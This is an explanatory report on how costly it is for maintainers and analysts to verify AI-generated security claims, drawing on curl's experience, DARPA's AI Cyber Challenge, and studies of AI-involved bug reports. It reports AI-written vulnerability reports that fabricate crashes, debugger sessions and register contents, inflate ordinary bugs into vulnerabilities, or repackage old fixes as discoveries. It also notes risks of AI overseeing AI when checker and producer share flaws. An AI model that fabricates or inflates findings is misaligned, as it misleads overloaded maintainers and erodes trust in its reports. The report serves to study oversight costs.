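# Checking AI Security Claims: What Humans Can Verify Cheaply and What They Cannot

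## What it means to check a security claim

A security claim is a statement about the safety of a computer system, for example that a program contains a flaw an attacker could use, that a repair removes the flaw, that a file is malicious, or that a certain group carried out an attack. Writing a credible claim used to take skill and time, which limited how many were made. AI systems now write them in bulk. People still do most of the checking, and the time it takes varies greatly with the kind of claim.

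A bug is any fault in a program, whether or not it affects security. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files. A patch is a code change meant to fix a fault, and malware is software written to do harm. Maintainers, the people responsible for open-source projects, do much of the work of judging security claims. Anyone may read and reuse the code in these projects, and many maintainers are volunteers. Security analysts do similar work inside companies and governments, sorting through alerts, suspicious files and traces of break-ins. Both groups start with triage, a first assessment of whether a report or alert is real, whether it matters and how urgent it is.

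Once maintainers accept a reported vulnerability as real, it normally gets a number in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The data-transfer tool curl, which runs in billions of devices, has a security team of seven experienced maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*. In blog posts collected with *curl on OSS-Scanner*, founder Daniel Stenberg writes that the team labels a new report as awaiting assessment, decides whether it describes a vulnerability and how severe it is, and publishes the CVE entry on the day the fixed version comes out.

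*The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg in May 2026 as saying that security reports were arriving at a rate of more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found AI involvement in 0.7% of bug reports across 101 open-source projects in 2024, and in 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only reports where people left some sign of AI use in the discussion.

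### Finding an answer and checking one

A bicycle lock with three number wheels has 1,000 possible combinations. Someone who has forgotten the right one will need about 500 tries on average to find it, but a friend who remembers it can show that it works in one try. Computer scientists study the same asymmetry in P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

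The lock also shows how the advantage can disappear. Calling out three digits takes no effort, so if strangers shout combinations at the owner all day, the owner does all the work, even though each check is quick. Checking an answer takes little work compared with finding a correct one, but it may take far more work than producing one that only looks correct. An AI-written vulnerability report can look correct without being so.

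Verification cost is the expert time, computing and delay needed to decide whether a claim is true to a stated level of confidence. The confidence level matters because a glance that leaves a maintainer 60% sure takes less work than an investigation that leaves her 99% sure. The work is also repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a paper about scientific publishing, points out that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it. At curl, the repetition starts within the team. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report engaged three or four people, for perhaps 30 minutes and sometimes up to three hours each. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for all their curl work.

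### Two meanings of the generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one. Researchers use the phrase for two quantities that are easy to confuse.

The economic question is how much it costs a human to check a claim compared with how much it costs an AI system to produce one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes AI labour as an industrial process that expands with computing power, and oversight as a human process that does not. Pesoli and Errico (2026) apply this point to security in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, arguing that AI can rapidly increase the number of reports while a project's capacity to validate, triage, patch and release stays roughly the same.

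The other quantity is a property of models. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked how much a language model's answers improve when a model grades them and keeps the ones it grades highly. Their definition is

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where f is the model that answers, g is the model that grades, and J is the average quality of the answers. (The full definition also covers schemes that give good answers more weight instead of discarding bad ones.) Suppose a model answers a maths question many times and 60% of its answers are right. It grades them itself and discards those with low grades. If 70% of the remainder are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement, here 10 points out of a possible 40, or 25%.

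They drew 128 answers to each question from two standard collections of maths problems. With nearly every grading method, the smallest models gained nothing from grading their own work, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. Larger models gained, and with some methods the relative gap rose steadily with training compute. When one model graded another, the gap grew with the grader's ability and shrank with the answering model's ability. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

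The ability to grade answers also varies by subject. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish factual gaps between verifying and producing an answer, such as recognising a name versus recalling it, from computational and aesthetic gaps. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When they then changed the facts, the models switched to producing the new answers but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them.

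A model with a large gap in Song's sense can clean up its output before any human sees it. This saves human time only if people can rely on the cleanup. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that if the AI that checks the work shares the weaknesses of the AI that produced it, both make the same mistakes, and oversight can measure as stable while it actually declines.

Both meanings matter for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can use limited effort to supervise AI systems that may outperform them at the task. This definition combines two difficulties, scarce human time and superior machine ability, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an older definition for each. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues stressed the limited supply of human oversight, and in 2022, Bowman and colleagues stressed systems that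 may outperform their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds expert understanding. Curl's experience fits that so far, since its maintainers can understand the reports but receive too many of them.

Checking is harder when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) requires a method to stay reliable even then. A common response is to use more AI. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight system itself. Whether security is a good area for testing such methods depends on how well people can check security claims.

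### Why the form of the claim matters

"There is an input that crashes this program" is an existence claim, so one example proves it. Anyone with the program can run the input and see whether it crashes. Security people call such an input a reproducer, or a proof of concept.

Successful runs cannot prove that "no input crashes this program" unless they cover every case. Edsger Dijkstra's August 1969 working paper *Structured programming* argued that a program has far too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness, so testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception when the set of inputs is finite, because one can try them all. That works for a bicycle lock, but a function that takes two 32-bit numbers already has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them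 all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Dijkstra's alternative was to prove correctness from the program's text. Machine-checked proofs now do this for some software, but they show only that the program meets an exact statement of what it must or must not do.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, extended the argument from programs to security in general. He argues that an observed failure can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because security concerns a future with no end date. He mentions having used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This neither shows that the password is safe nor refutes someone who calls it unsafe, and Herley is mainly interested in the second point. No observation can disprove a warning of the form "without this measure you are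 not secure", so defenders keep adding measures as new attacks appear and have no evidence that would justify dropping one. Similarly, a year without incident does not disprove an AI-written warning that some code is "potentially unsafe".

Checking a claim about intent or authorship requires evidence from outside the program, such as who controlled a server, what the users had agreed to, or what the suspects did elsewhere. A program that copies a user's files to a distant server may be a backup tool or spyware, and a coding error that lets intruders in looks the same whether the programmer made it by accident or on purpose. Running the program more times does not settle these questions, and a careful attacker may have planted some of the outside evidence.

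Most real claims mix these forms. A typical vulnerability report contains the claims that an input causes a crash and that the crash lets an attacker do something the project forbids. Running the input checks only whether it causes the crash.

### Four questions for any security judgment

1. Is there an oracle, meaning an automatic test of whether the answer is right?
2. How much expert time does the check take?
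3. Does it cost more to refute a false claim than to confirm a true one?
4. When, if ever, does the truth come out?

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a useful oracle: it must track the truth, take far less work than producing a candidate answer, and hold up when someone trains an AI system specifically to pass it. The paper finds such tests only in formally grounded domains, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges fail the third condition under enough pressure. In a simulation in the paper, a checker picks the best of many candidates using scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. It captures about half the gain a perfect checker would, and producing more candidates does not raise that fraction. Some security claims fall within the formally grounded domains, since running a program can show that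 it crashes, but others fall well outside them.

The expert time needed to check a security claim is hard to estimate because it depends on the claim's quality, sometimes in unexpected ways. In the October 2026 slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing a report takes hours to days and that better reports take longer.

Refuting a security claim takes more work than confirming one, because a maintainer can confirm a flaw with one working example, but to refute the claim she has to show that no route through the code leads to the fault described. Some false reports are still quick to reject, such as an early fabricated one, dissected in Stenberg's slides, that named a function that did not exist. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, the bottleneck has since moved from spotting obviously flawed reports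 to deciding whether a well-structured one corresponds to a real vulnerability. The survey describes one especially awkward case, in which a language model repackages an old, unrecorded fix as a new discovery and there may be no public record to contradict it.

Security claims differ in how soon people learn whether they were true. A crash is visible within seconds, but a flaw that everybody missed may surface years later, when someone exploits it, or never. If the truth never comes out, nobody can measure how often the checkers were right.

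### The arithmetic of checking

A simple formula connects the quality of a stream of claims to the labour it causes. If each check takes *t* hours and a share *p* of the claims turn out to be true, then 100 claims cost 100 × *t* hours and yield 100 × *p* confirmed findings. So

expert time per confirmed finding = *t* / *p*

Suppose, for illustration, that each claim takes half an hour to check. If 16% are confirmed, which is about the rate Stenberg gave for curl in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), each true finding takes roughly 3 hours of checking. At 5%, curl's rate in the first half of 2025, it takes 10 hours. If refuting a claim takes longer than confirming one, a low rate adds even more time, because there are more false claims to refute for each true finding.

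| Share confirmed | Hours per true finding, every check half an hour | Hours per true finding, refutations a full hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 16% | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 19.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 99.5 |

Real projects can spend more time per vulnerability than the half-hour row shows. If three or four people each spend half an hour on a report, as at curl in 2025, checking it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. When 5% of reports are confirmed, that is 30 to 40 hours of work for each real vulnerability. Raising the confirmed share from 5% to 16% cuts the checking time per vulnerability by a factor of 3.2, but that saving disappears if the better reports take 96 minutes to check instead of 30.

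The formula ignores missed flaws because it includes precision (the share of positive claims that are true) but not recall (the share of true cases found). A tool that reports one real vulnerability and misses ninety-nine others gets a perfect score. The formula also treats every rejected report as waste, though many of them identify ordinary bugs worth fixing.

Stenberg's slides quote a worked example with much larger numbers. It comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. The company ran a basic scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, over a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high-severity. Contrast Security then priced a security engineer at $72 an hour and allowed 30 minutes per finding:

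3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 = about $128,000

That is 1,780 hours, close to a working year for one person. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check, so a free scanner would have reduced the total cost by only 0.25%. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery through AI, shows more generally that when checking costs far more than generating, the capacity to check determines how fast discovery proceeds.

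The $128,000 figure deserves some suspicion because Contrast Security sells security products, and its article ends by recommending the kind of runtime monitoring it offers. The figure is a projection that assumes each check takes half an hour. The company concedes that many of the findings are not worth triaging, and checking only the 1,000 high-severity ones would cost $36,000 on the same assumptions. More important, the company doesn't report what share of the full list was confirmed as real. It says only that the vast majority was noise, and describes two supposedly critical findings that turned out to be harmless. The cost per true finding is therefore unknown. If 5% of the findings were real, each real one would cost about $720 in labour; if 1% were, it would cost $3,600.

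The ratio is also specific to one cheap scanning method. Contrast Security tried a more careful method on part of the same code, using specialised AI agents to trace how data moved through the program. The findings were better and triage cost much less. But the company estimated that a full run would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees alone, or $65,000 to $150,000 including human checking.

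## Does the reported flaw exist?

A memory-safety flaw makes a program read or write memory it shouldn't, for example by copying a long name into a space meant for a short one. Such flaws are common in C and C++, two older languages that rely on the programmer to keep memory access within bounds. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which these flaws make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. Claims about them are among the easiest security claims to check, because software can detect the fault while the program runs.

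### Running the reproducer

A maintainer who receives a memory-safety report with a reproducer can check it in four steps:

1. Build the affected version with a sanitizer switched on. A sanitizer is a set of extra checks that the compiler inserts at risky points in a test version of the program, such as memory operations. An ordinary build may carry on after a bad write as if nothing had happened, whereas the test version stops at once.
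2. Run the reproducer in isolation, for instance in a container or on a spare machine, since it comes from a stranger and may itself do harm.
3. Read the sanitizer's error report, which gives the type of fault and the place in the code where it occurred. If these don't match the written report, the input has probably set off some other fault.
4. Once a fix exists, run the same input on the fixed version and confirm that it no longer fails.

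These checks require a working setup but no theory of why the code is wrong. Getting the setup working can take longer than everything else. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from its public report, and much longer when they had no usable reproducer. Maintainers have an advantage because they already know how to build their own program.

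CyberGym tests AI systems on 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The system receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to write a reproducer. Wang and colleagues then run that reproducer on both the old and the repaired versions, and count a success only if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not.

A crash in the old version shows that the input triggers some fault, but a large program may contain many, and the input may have hit an unrelated one. As in a controlled experiment, the repair ideally changes only one thing, so if the crash disappears along with the flaw, the flaw very probably caused it. This test is only as reliable as the repair. If a patch closes one route to a flaw but leaves another open, a valid reproducer can crash both versions and be counted as a failure. Wang and colleagues examined inputs that crashed supposedly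 repaired programs and found at least 17 incomplete patches and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

A maintainer with a new report can't run this comparison yet because there is no repaired version. She has to judge from one crash and the sanitizer's error report whether the reported flaw caused the crash.

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, used reproducers as proof of a bug in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven automated systems worked on 53 software projects for about 143 hours without human help. The scored projects contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written. A system earned one or two points for a reproducer and three to six for a patch. A reproducer scored lower because it only proves that the bug exists, according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026).

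Checking was quick by human standards, since the projects took between 16 seconds and about eight minutes to build. Running the reproducers submitted by one finalist, Theori, was enough to show that only 61.8% of them were valid. Counting flaws was harder than confirming crashes. One system submitted more than 1,200 reproducers for a single vulnerability. In another case, several systems' deduplication tools merged five separate memory errors that were a few lines apart in the same function.

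### From a crash to a claim about the real program

A passed check shows that the input can trigger the fault in the version tested, but not that an attacker could deliver that input. Many reproducers use a harness, a small test program that feeds data straight into one function of a larger project. If the harness calls the function in a way the documentation forbids, the crash is real but the mistake is in the harness.

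Liu and colleagues took precautions against this before sending maintainers 53 reports of bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. They reran each reproducer on the latest version, and reviewers checked for misuse of the functions. Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. One of the rejected failures occurred only with sanitizers switched on. Maintainers agreed that the second was a weakness but did not think it worth fixing.

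A reproducer can also succeed against something other than the real program. In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular library for building web applications, repaired a severe flaw known as React2Shell. Defenders wanted reproducers to test their own servers, and Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counted nearly 145 public ones of varying quality, amid many fakes. According to *Red herrings and AI slop debunking React2Shell misinformation*, by the security company Miggo, many early reproducers worked only because their writers had replaced parts of the server with stand-ins, creating conditions that don't occur in real applications. Miggo attributes much of the confusion to the patch, which mixed the repair with many unrelated changes and led analysts to examine the wrong code.

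A reproducer of this kind seems to confirm a wrong explanation when it is run as supplied. An administrator who runs it against her own server sees nothing happen and could wrongly conclude that the server is safe.

### Why a failed reproduction settles so little

When a reproducer fails, the claim may be false, or the maintainer may have used the wrong version, build options or test.

In the DARPA contest, for example, one flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each reproducer 100 times by default, but some competing systems ran theirs once, got no crash and discarded valid evidence. Another flaw was an arithmetic overflow, a result too large for the space reserved for it. The usual sanitizer for memory errors does not check for this, so systems needed a different one. Several teams had included it, but only one handled the flaw correctly. The teams were finalists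 in a two-year contest, with large computing budgets and strong reasons to get the setup right.

The contest also tested whether teams could refute false warnings. Organisers sent out 13 warnings of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, eight true and five false. Three teams relied mainly on reproducers, declaring a warning true if one of theirs matched it. They had no way to declare a warning false, and one team wrongly matched reproducers to two of the five false ones. Two teams that let a language model judge the warnings could answer all 13, and got 10 and 9 right. Current models would probably do better, but their judgments still wouldn't demonstrate a flaw as a successful reproducer does.

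In *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*, Devansh gives an invented but realistic example of human triage. He leads a triage team at HackerOne, a platform through which companies and open-source projects receive vulnerability reports. In the example, three volunteers read a well-presented report about a memory error. One tries the report's steps and finds that they depend on test cases that don't exist. Another looks for the function and can't find it in the form described. The third searches for similar code that might have the same problem, in case the reporter was right about the flaw but wrong about its location. Each works for an hour and a half, so it takes 4.5 person-hours to establish that the reported flaw doesn't exist. This figure is not a measurement, but it falls within the range that curl's security team reported for its own work.

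Maintainers spend most of that time being fair to the reporter. A maintainer could close the report as soon as the steps fail, but she would then sometimes dismiss a real vulnerability because the reporter described it badly. How far she searches depends on how sure she wants to be, so the time needed to refute a claim has no natural limit.

Some reports can still be refuted quickly. Liu and colleagues describe a report that the Browser-use project received, with ten findings generated by an AI security product. One attack scenario, labelled as validated, worked only if an attacker could change a certain web address. Someone from the project replied that the address was a constant in the code. This false premise invalidated the whole scenario, but spotting it took someone who knew the code. According to Devansh, reports built around real code snippets are as useless as those with invented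 functions if the analysis is wrong, and they take longer to disprove.

### Curl, from invented crashes to real bugs

Between 2019 and mid-2025, the curl project paid more than $90,000 in rewards for 81 genuine security problems. Such a scheme, called a bug bounty, is meant to encourage skilled people to look for flaws, but during 2025 it also gave unskilled people a reason to ask chatbots for flaws to report. According to the post *Death by a thousand slops*, the project was receiving about two reports a week that year, and by early July about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", the common name for worthless machine-made text. Eight of these time-wasting reports arrived in the week before the post was published.

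The fabrications went beyond imaginary functions. The report that Stenberg dissects in his slides described a crash that never happened, and it included made-up contents of the processor's registers and a made-up session with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Such details normally make a report more believable, but a language model can write a crash transcript as easily as the rest of the report. A reproducer is harder to fake because the maintainer runs it herself.

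HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects their report, but this does little to deter someone who can open a new account. The share of reports that curl confirmed eventually fell below 5%, and curl closed its bounty on 1 February 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called this move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying rewards.

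According to *High-Quality Chaos*, reports after that were arriving at about double the 2025 rate by April, and 15 to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. More of the rest than before were real bugs with no security impact. Almost every report showed signs of AI use.

Ending the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but it can't be the whole explanation. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Liu and colleagues also cite Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, who noticed a shift from junk to real reports. Better AI tools would affect all of these projects at once, regardless of their reward policies.

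The improvement did not reduce the work of reviewing reports. If the number of reports doubles while the confirmed share rises from 5% to about 16%, a team receives roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities, but also about 77% more reports that are not vulnerabilities, which it still has to read.

Each report also takes longer to handle, because a correct one goes through every step of the process. Stenberg says he verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code, writes a public advisory, and discusses all of it with the reporter and the team. A false report seldom gets past the first two steps, often because the function it describes doesn't exist or the crash doesn't happen. By October 2026 slop had practically vanished from curl's inbox, and Stenberg described the new reports as accurate but far too wordy, running to hundreds of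 lines and repeating themselves. The team also gets detailed duplicates, because many people run the same tools on the same code.

Stenberg says that AI often supplies good reproducers, which used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job and now take a prompt or two. These help show whether the flaw exists, but somebody still has to do the rest of the work on his list, and more reports now reach that stage.

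### A wider sample: 120,918 bug reports

Curl is a single project whose founder talks about it unusually often. Liu and colleagues looked for the same changes across 101 projects. They drew 100 at random from 376 popular GitHub repositories in eight programming languages and added the Linux kernel. Among 171,819 entries opened between January 2024 and September 2026, they identified 120,918 bug reports, with about half a million comments.

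There were too many reports for people to read, so a language model, GLM 5.3, went through each one and its discussion. It recorded whether AI had discovered the bug, had helped a person who had run into it, or had no visible role. It also recorded how complete the report was and what the maintainers decided. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then labelled the whole collection again. Three reviewers with software engineering backgrounds settled the cases where the two models' labels differed. They also checked a sample of 500 entries that the model had classed as bug reports and agreed with every classification.

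This design is reasonable for the scale, but it would obviously miss any error that both models made, because reviewers checked only the cases where the models disagreed. The comparison group also includes hidden AI use, which probably makes the groups look more alike than they are.

The models and reviewers found 3,000 reports with AI involvement. AI had assisted a person in 2,508 of them and discovered the bug in 396. In the other 96, maintainers only suspected that AI had been used.

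| | No visible AI | AI-assisted | AI-discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly complete report | 33.8% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Maintainers confirmed the bug | 29.2% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Maintainers rejected it | 27.8% | 20.6% | 12.1% |
| No clear verdict | 43.0% | 47.0% | 62.4% |
| Confirmed, among decided reports | 51.3% | 61.2% | 67.8% |

Most AI-involved reports are recent and concentrated in certain projects, which may explain their apparent advantage in the bottom row. When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, AI-involved reports were still more complete, by 8.7 percentage points, but the difference in validity disappeared. A full description of steps, expected behaviour and affected component is therefore weak evidence that an AI-involved report is more likely to be valid than others from the same project and quarter. Across the whole dataset, however, more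 complete reports were more often valid.

The 62.37% of AI-discovered reports without a verdict matter more than the 67.8% confirmed among the rest, because the share of valid reports could be anywhere from about 26%, if every undecided report were false, to about 88%, if every one were true. Many have no verdict because nobody has tried to reach one. Fewer than a fifth received a maintainer reply within 30 days. Of the 160 reports closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. About half of the AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code, so there was often no user with a broken program waiting for an answer. Liu and colleagues think this gives maintainers little incentive to investigate.

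The same caution applies to the trend. Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the confirmed share rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter. But the undecided share also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026, perhaps partly because the newest reports had had less time to receive a verdict.

#### Reproducing a bug and writing about it

Liu and colleagues also examined which uses of AI were associated with valid reports. They fitted a statistical model to the 68,773 reports that had a verdict, accounting for the project, the quarter and the role AI had played. When AI had helped to reproduce or test the bug, the odds of a valid verdict (the chance that it is valid divided by the chance that it is not) were 2.25 times as high. For a report with an even chance of being valid, that would mean a rise from 50% to 69%. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.16 to 4.38, or from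 54% to 81% in the same example.

When AI had helped to write the report, the ratio was 1.05, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The ratio for help with diagnosis was in between, at 1.42.

These are associations. A person who asks AI to reproduce a bug may be more careful in general, and someone whose claim is false may find that out during the attempt and never send the report. Either way, a maintainer can learn more from an attempt at reproduction than from polished prose.

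The reproducers themselves need checking. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers that people had openly attributed to AI (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the others. The difference is statistically significant, but the AI sample is small. Maintainers used 13 of the 34, a somewhat higher share than for other reproducers, and asked for more information about the remaining 13. Liu and colleagues think many AI-generated materials fail because the reporter gave the model too little information about how the program actually ran, and it filled the gaps with assumptions.

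Maintainers can also confirm a bug but find errors in the reporter's account of it. In reports they accepted as valid, whether or not AI was used, they rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes. More complete reports shift maintainers' work more than they reduce it. Compared with the least complete reports, the most complete ones drew 0.145 fewer requests for information per report, but 0.285 more actions to validate the bug and 0.212 more to resolve it.

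These figures describe bug reports in general, and the percentages may not apply to security reports. Most of the bugs came up in ordinary use of the software, and the data come from public discussions, whereas projects such as curl take vulnerability reports in private so that attackers don't read them first. Having run something is probably still an advantage in security reports, since it doesn't depend on the kind of bug.

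### Flaws that produce no crash

A sanitizer works because some rules hold for every program, such as not writing past the end of its memory. People have extended the idea beyond memory errors. The DARPA contest's Java projects, for instance, included flaws that let an input reach files it shouldn't or run its own commands, and test tools can watch for such actions.

Many security rules are specific to one program. If a clinic's booking system lets receptionists open patients' medical notes, that may be a serious access-control flaw at one clinic and how staff prepare for appointments at another. If an online shop accepts two discount codes on the same order, that could be a promotion or a business-logic flaw, meaning that each part of the program works but customers can combine the parts in a way the owner never wanted. In both cases the program does what its code says, so a sanitizer won't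 detect anything. A reproducer can show within seconds that a receptionist can open the notes, but somebody has to know what the program was meant to allow before calling this a flaw.

Wang and colleagues restricted CyberGym to memory-safety flaws that sanitizers can detect, partly because these can be checked reliably and automatically. They acknowledge that this leaves out many other kinds of security flaw. High scores on CyberGym are therefore weak evidence that an AI system can recognise flaws like those in the clinic and discount examples.

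People can sometimes confirm a reported flaw without a crash by comparing the code with what its programmers wrote that it should do. Liu and colleagues give an example from March 2026, when someone using Anthropic's model Claude reported a fault in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. According to the comment beside it, a piece of code was supposed to stop if either of two inputs was missing, but its test was the wrong way round. The reporter admitted to not being an expert on the type of processor involved, but this mattered little because the comment and the code plainly disagreed. The maintainer confirmed the mistake and promised a fix with new tests.

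The comparison can go badly wrong without such a statement, or when the reader misunderstands it. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 AI findings, one of which recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. In Liu and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the AI-involved reports that maintainers rejected described behaviour that the developers had intended.

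## Is it a security problem, and how serious?

In *not a security issue* (2026), a developer describes running AI scanners on curl's code in May 2026. One scanner found that curl works through a list of form fields with a function that can call itself without limit. It wrote a 150,000-line configuration file, ran curl with it, and got a crash and a sanitizer report. Anyone could reproduce the fault, but the scanner filed it as an ordinary bug because the crash happens only if a user runs curl with a file or command that an attacker has supplied, and curl's maintainers don't count that as a security problem.

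### From bug to vulnerability

Maintainers need to know who controls the input before they can decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a flaw that depends on tricking someone into running a crafted curl command isn't a vulnerability, because an attacker who can do that could just as easily get the victim to run a command that deletes all their files.

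They also ask what the attacker gains. Curl should guard against malicious servers, but if a server can only make curl crash, the team will usually call the flaw a bug rather than a security problem. The server could already cause similar trouble by stalling or sending endless data, and applications that use curl have to cope with crashes anyway.

The documentation matters because other programmers rely on it when they write their own code. *not a security issue* contrasts two functions that don't behave as documented. One should return an empty value when something goes wrong but raises an error instead, which is a nuisance. The other should neutralise dangerous code in text before a web page displays it but fails to, which is a vulnerability because programmers rely on the function to protect their users.

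Many projects write down their threat model, a statement of the attackers and misuse they try to guard against. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, treats data from the network as untrusted but trusts the operating system and the developer's code. A report of an attack that requires a malicious operating system is therefore out of scope, even if its reproducer works.

### Forty-five claims about curl

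OSS Scanner is an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects for security problems. Curl's maintainers enrolled at the end of October 2026, and on 5 November they received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. The findings came with reproducers and, in many cases, suggested patches. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers worked through them over the following days and reached these initial verdicts:

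| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11.1% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The maintainers rated all five vulnerabilities low, including the one reported as medium. The completely wrong finding was the one mentioned earlier, and following its advice would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

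Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is an excellent result judged only on whether the faults existed. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but called things vulnerabilities far too readily.

About 43% of ordinary reports to curl earlier in 2026 turned out to be "just a bug". Together with the 15 to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities in the spring, nearly 60% pointed to a real fault. The scanner's reports pointed to a real fault much more often, but only 12% of those faults were vulnerabilities, compared with roughly 27% for ordinary reports.

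Part of that difference comes from curl's stricter standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. The team had begun to tighten it, and now more often dismisses flaws that need a bizarre sequence of options no real application is likely to use. At the ordinary rate, about 11 of the scanner's 41 real faults would have counted as vulnerabilities instead of 5, so the stricter standard would explain the whole difference if it ruled out six findings. Stenberg doesn't say how many it ruled out.

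The curl team has a practical reason for being stricter. Every confirmed vulnerability needs an advisory and a CVE number, and many organisations then have to react to it. The team can't accept low-severity flaws as vulnerabilities and then decline to issue CVE numbers for them, because somebody else could issue the numbers through the CVE system's appeals process.

Two other AI-assisted reviews of curl in 2026 also yielded far fewer vulnerabilities than reported findings. One, in the spring, used Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model initially released only to selected partners. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of investigating, the security team was left with one. Three of the others described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation, and one was just a bug. In June, an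 engineer from Trail of Bits, a security company working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the team treated one as a vulnerability.

People reported bugs as vulnerabilities long before they had AI to help. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, a post from about four years ago, Stenberg wrote that only 17 of the 129 reports curl had received in the previous two years (13%) were vulnerabilities. He called telling bugs from vulnerabilities one of his toughest jobs.

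Stenberg can also change his mind, though few people know the code better. In Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, his weekly email, he wrote that on the Friday afternoon he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then withdrew the verdict and decided "this is just a bug". Under curl's procedure, anyone can object to a verdict, and the team will reassess it if the argument is convincing.

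### How CVSS produces a score

Once a team accepts that a flaw is a vulnerability, someone usually has to rate its severity. Most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The main score in version 3.1, the Base Score, is calculated from the answers to eight questions about the flaw.

| Input | What the scorer decides | Possible answers |
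|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where the attacker can reach the flaw | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
| Privileges required (PR) | How much access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None, required |
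| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | None, low, high |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | None, low, high |
| Availability (A) | How much the attacker can disrupt the service | None, low, high |

Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. If the scope is unchanged, the calculation is

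impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability

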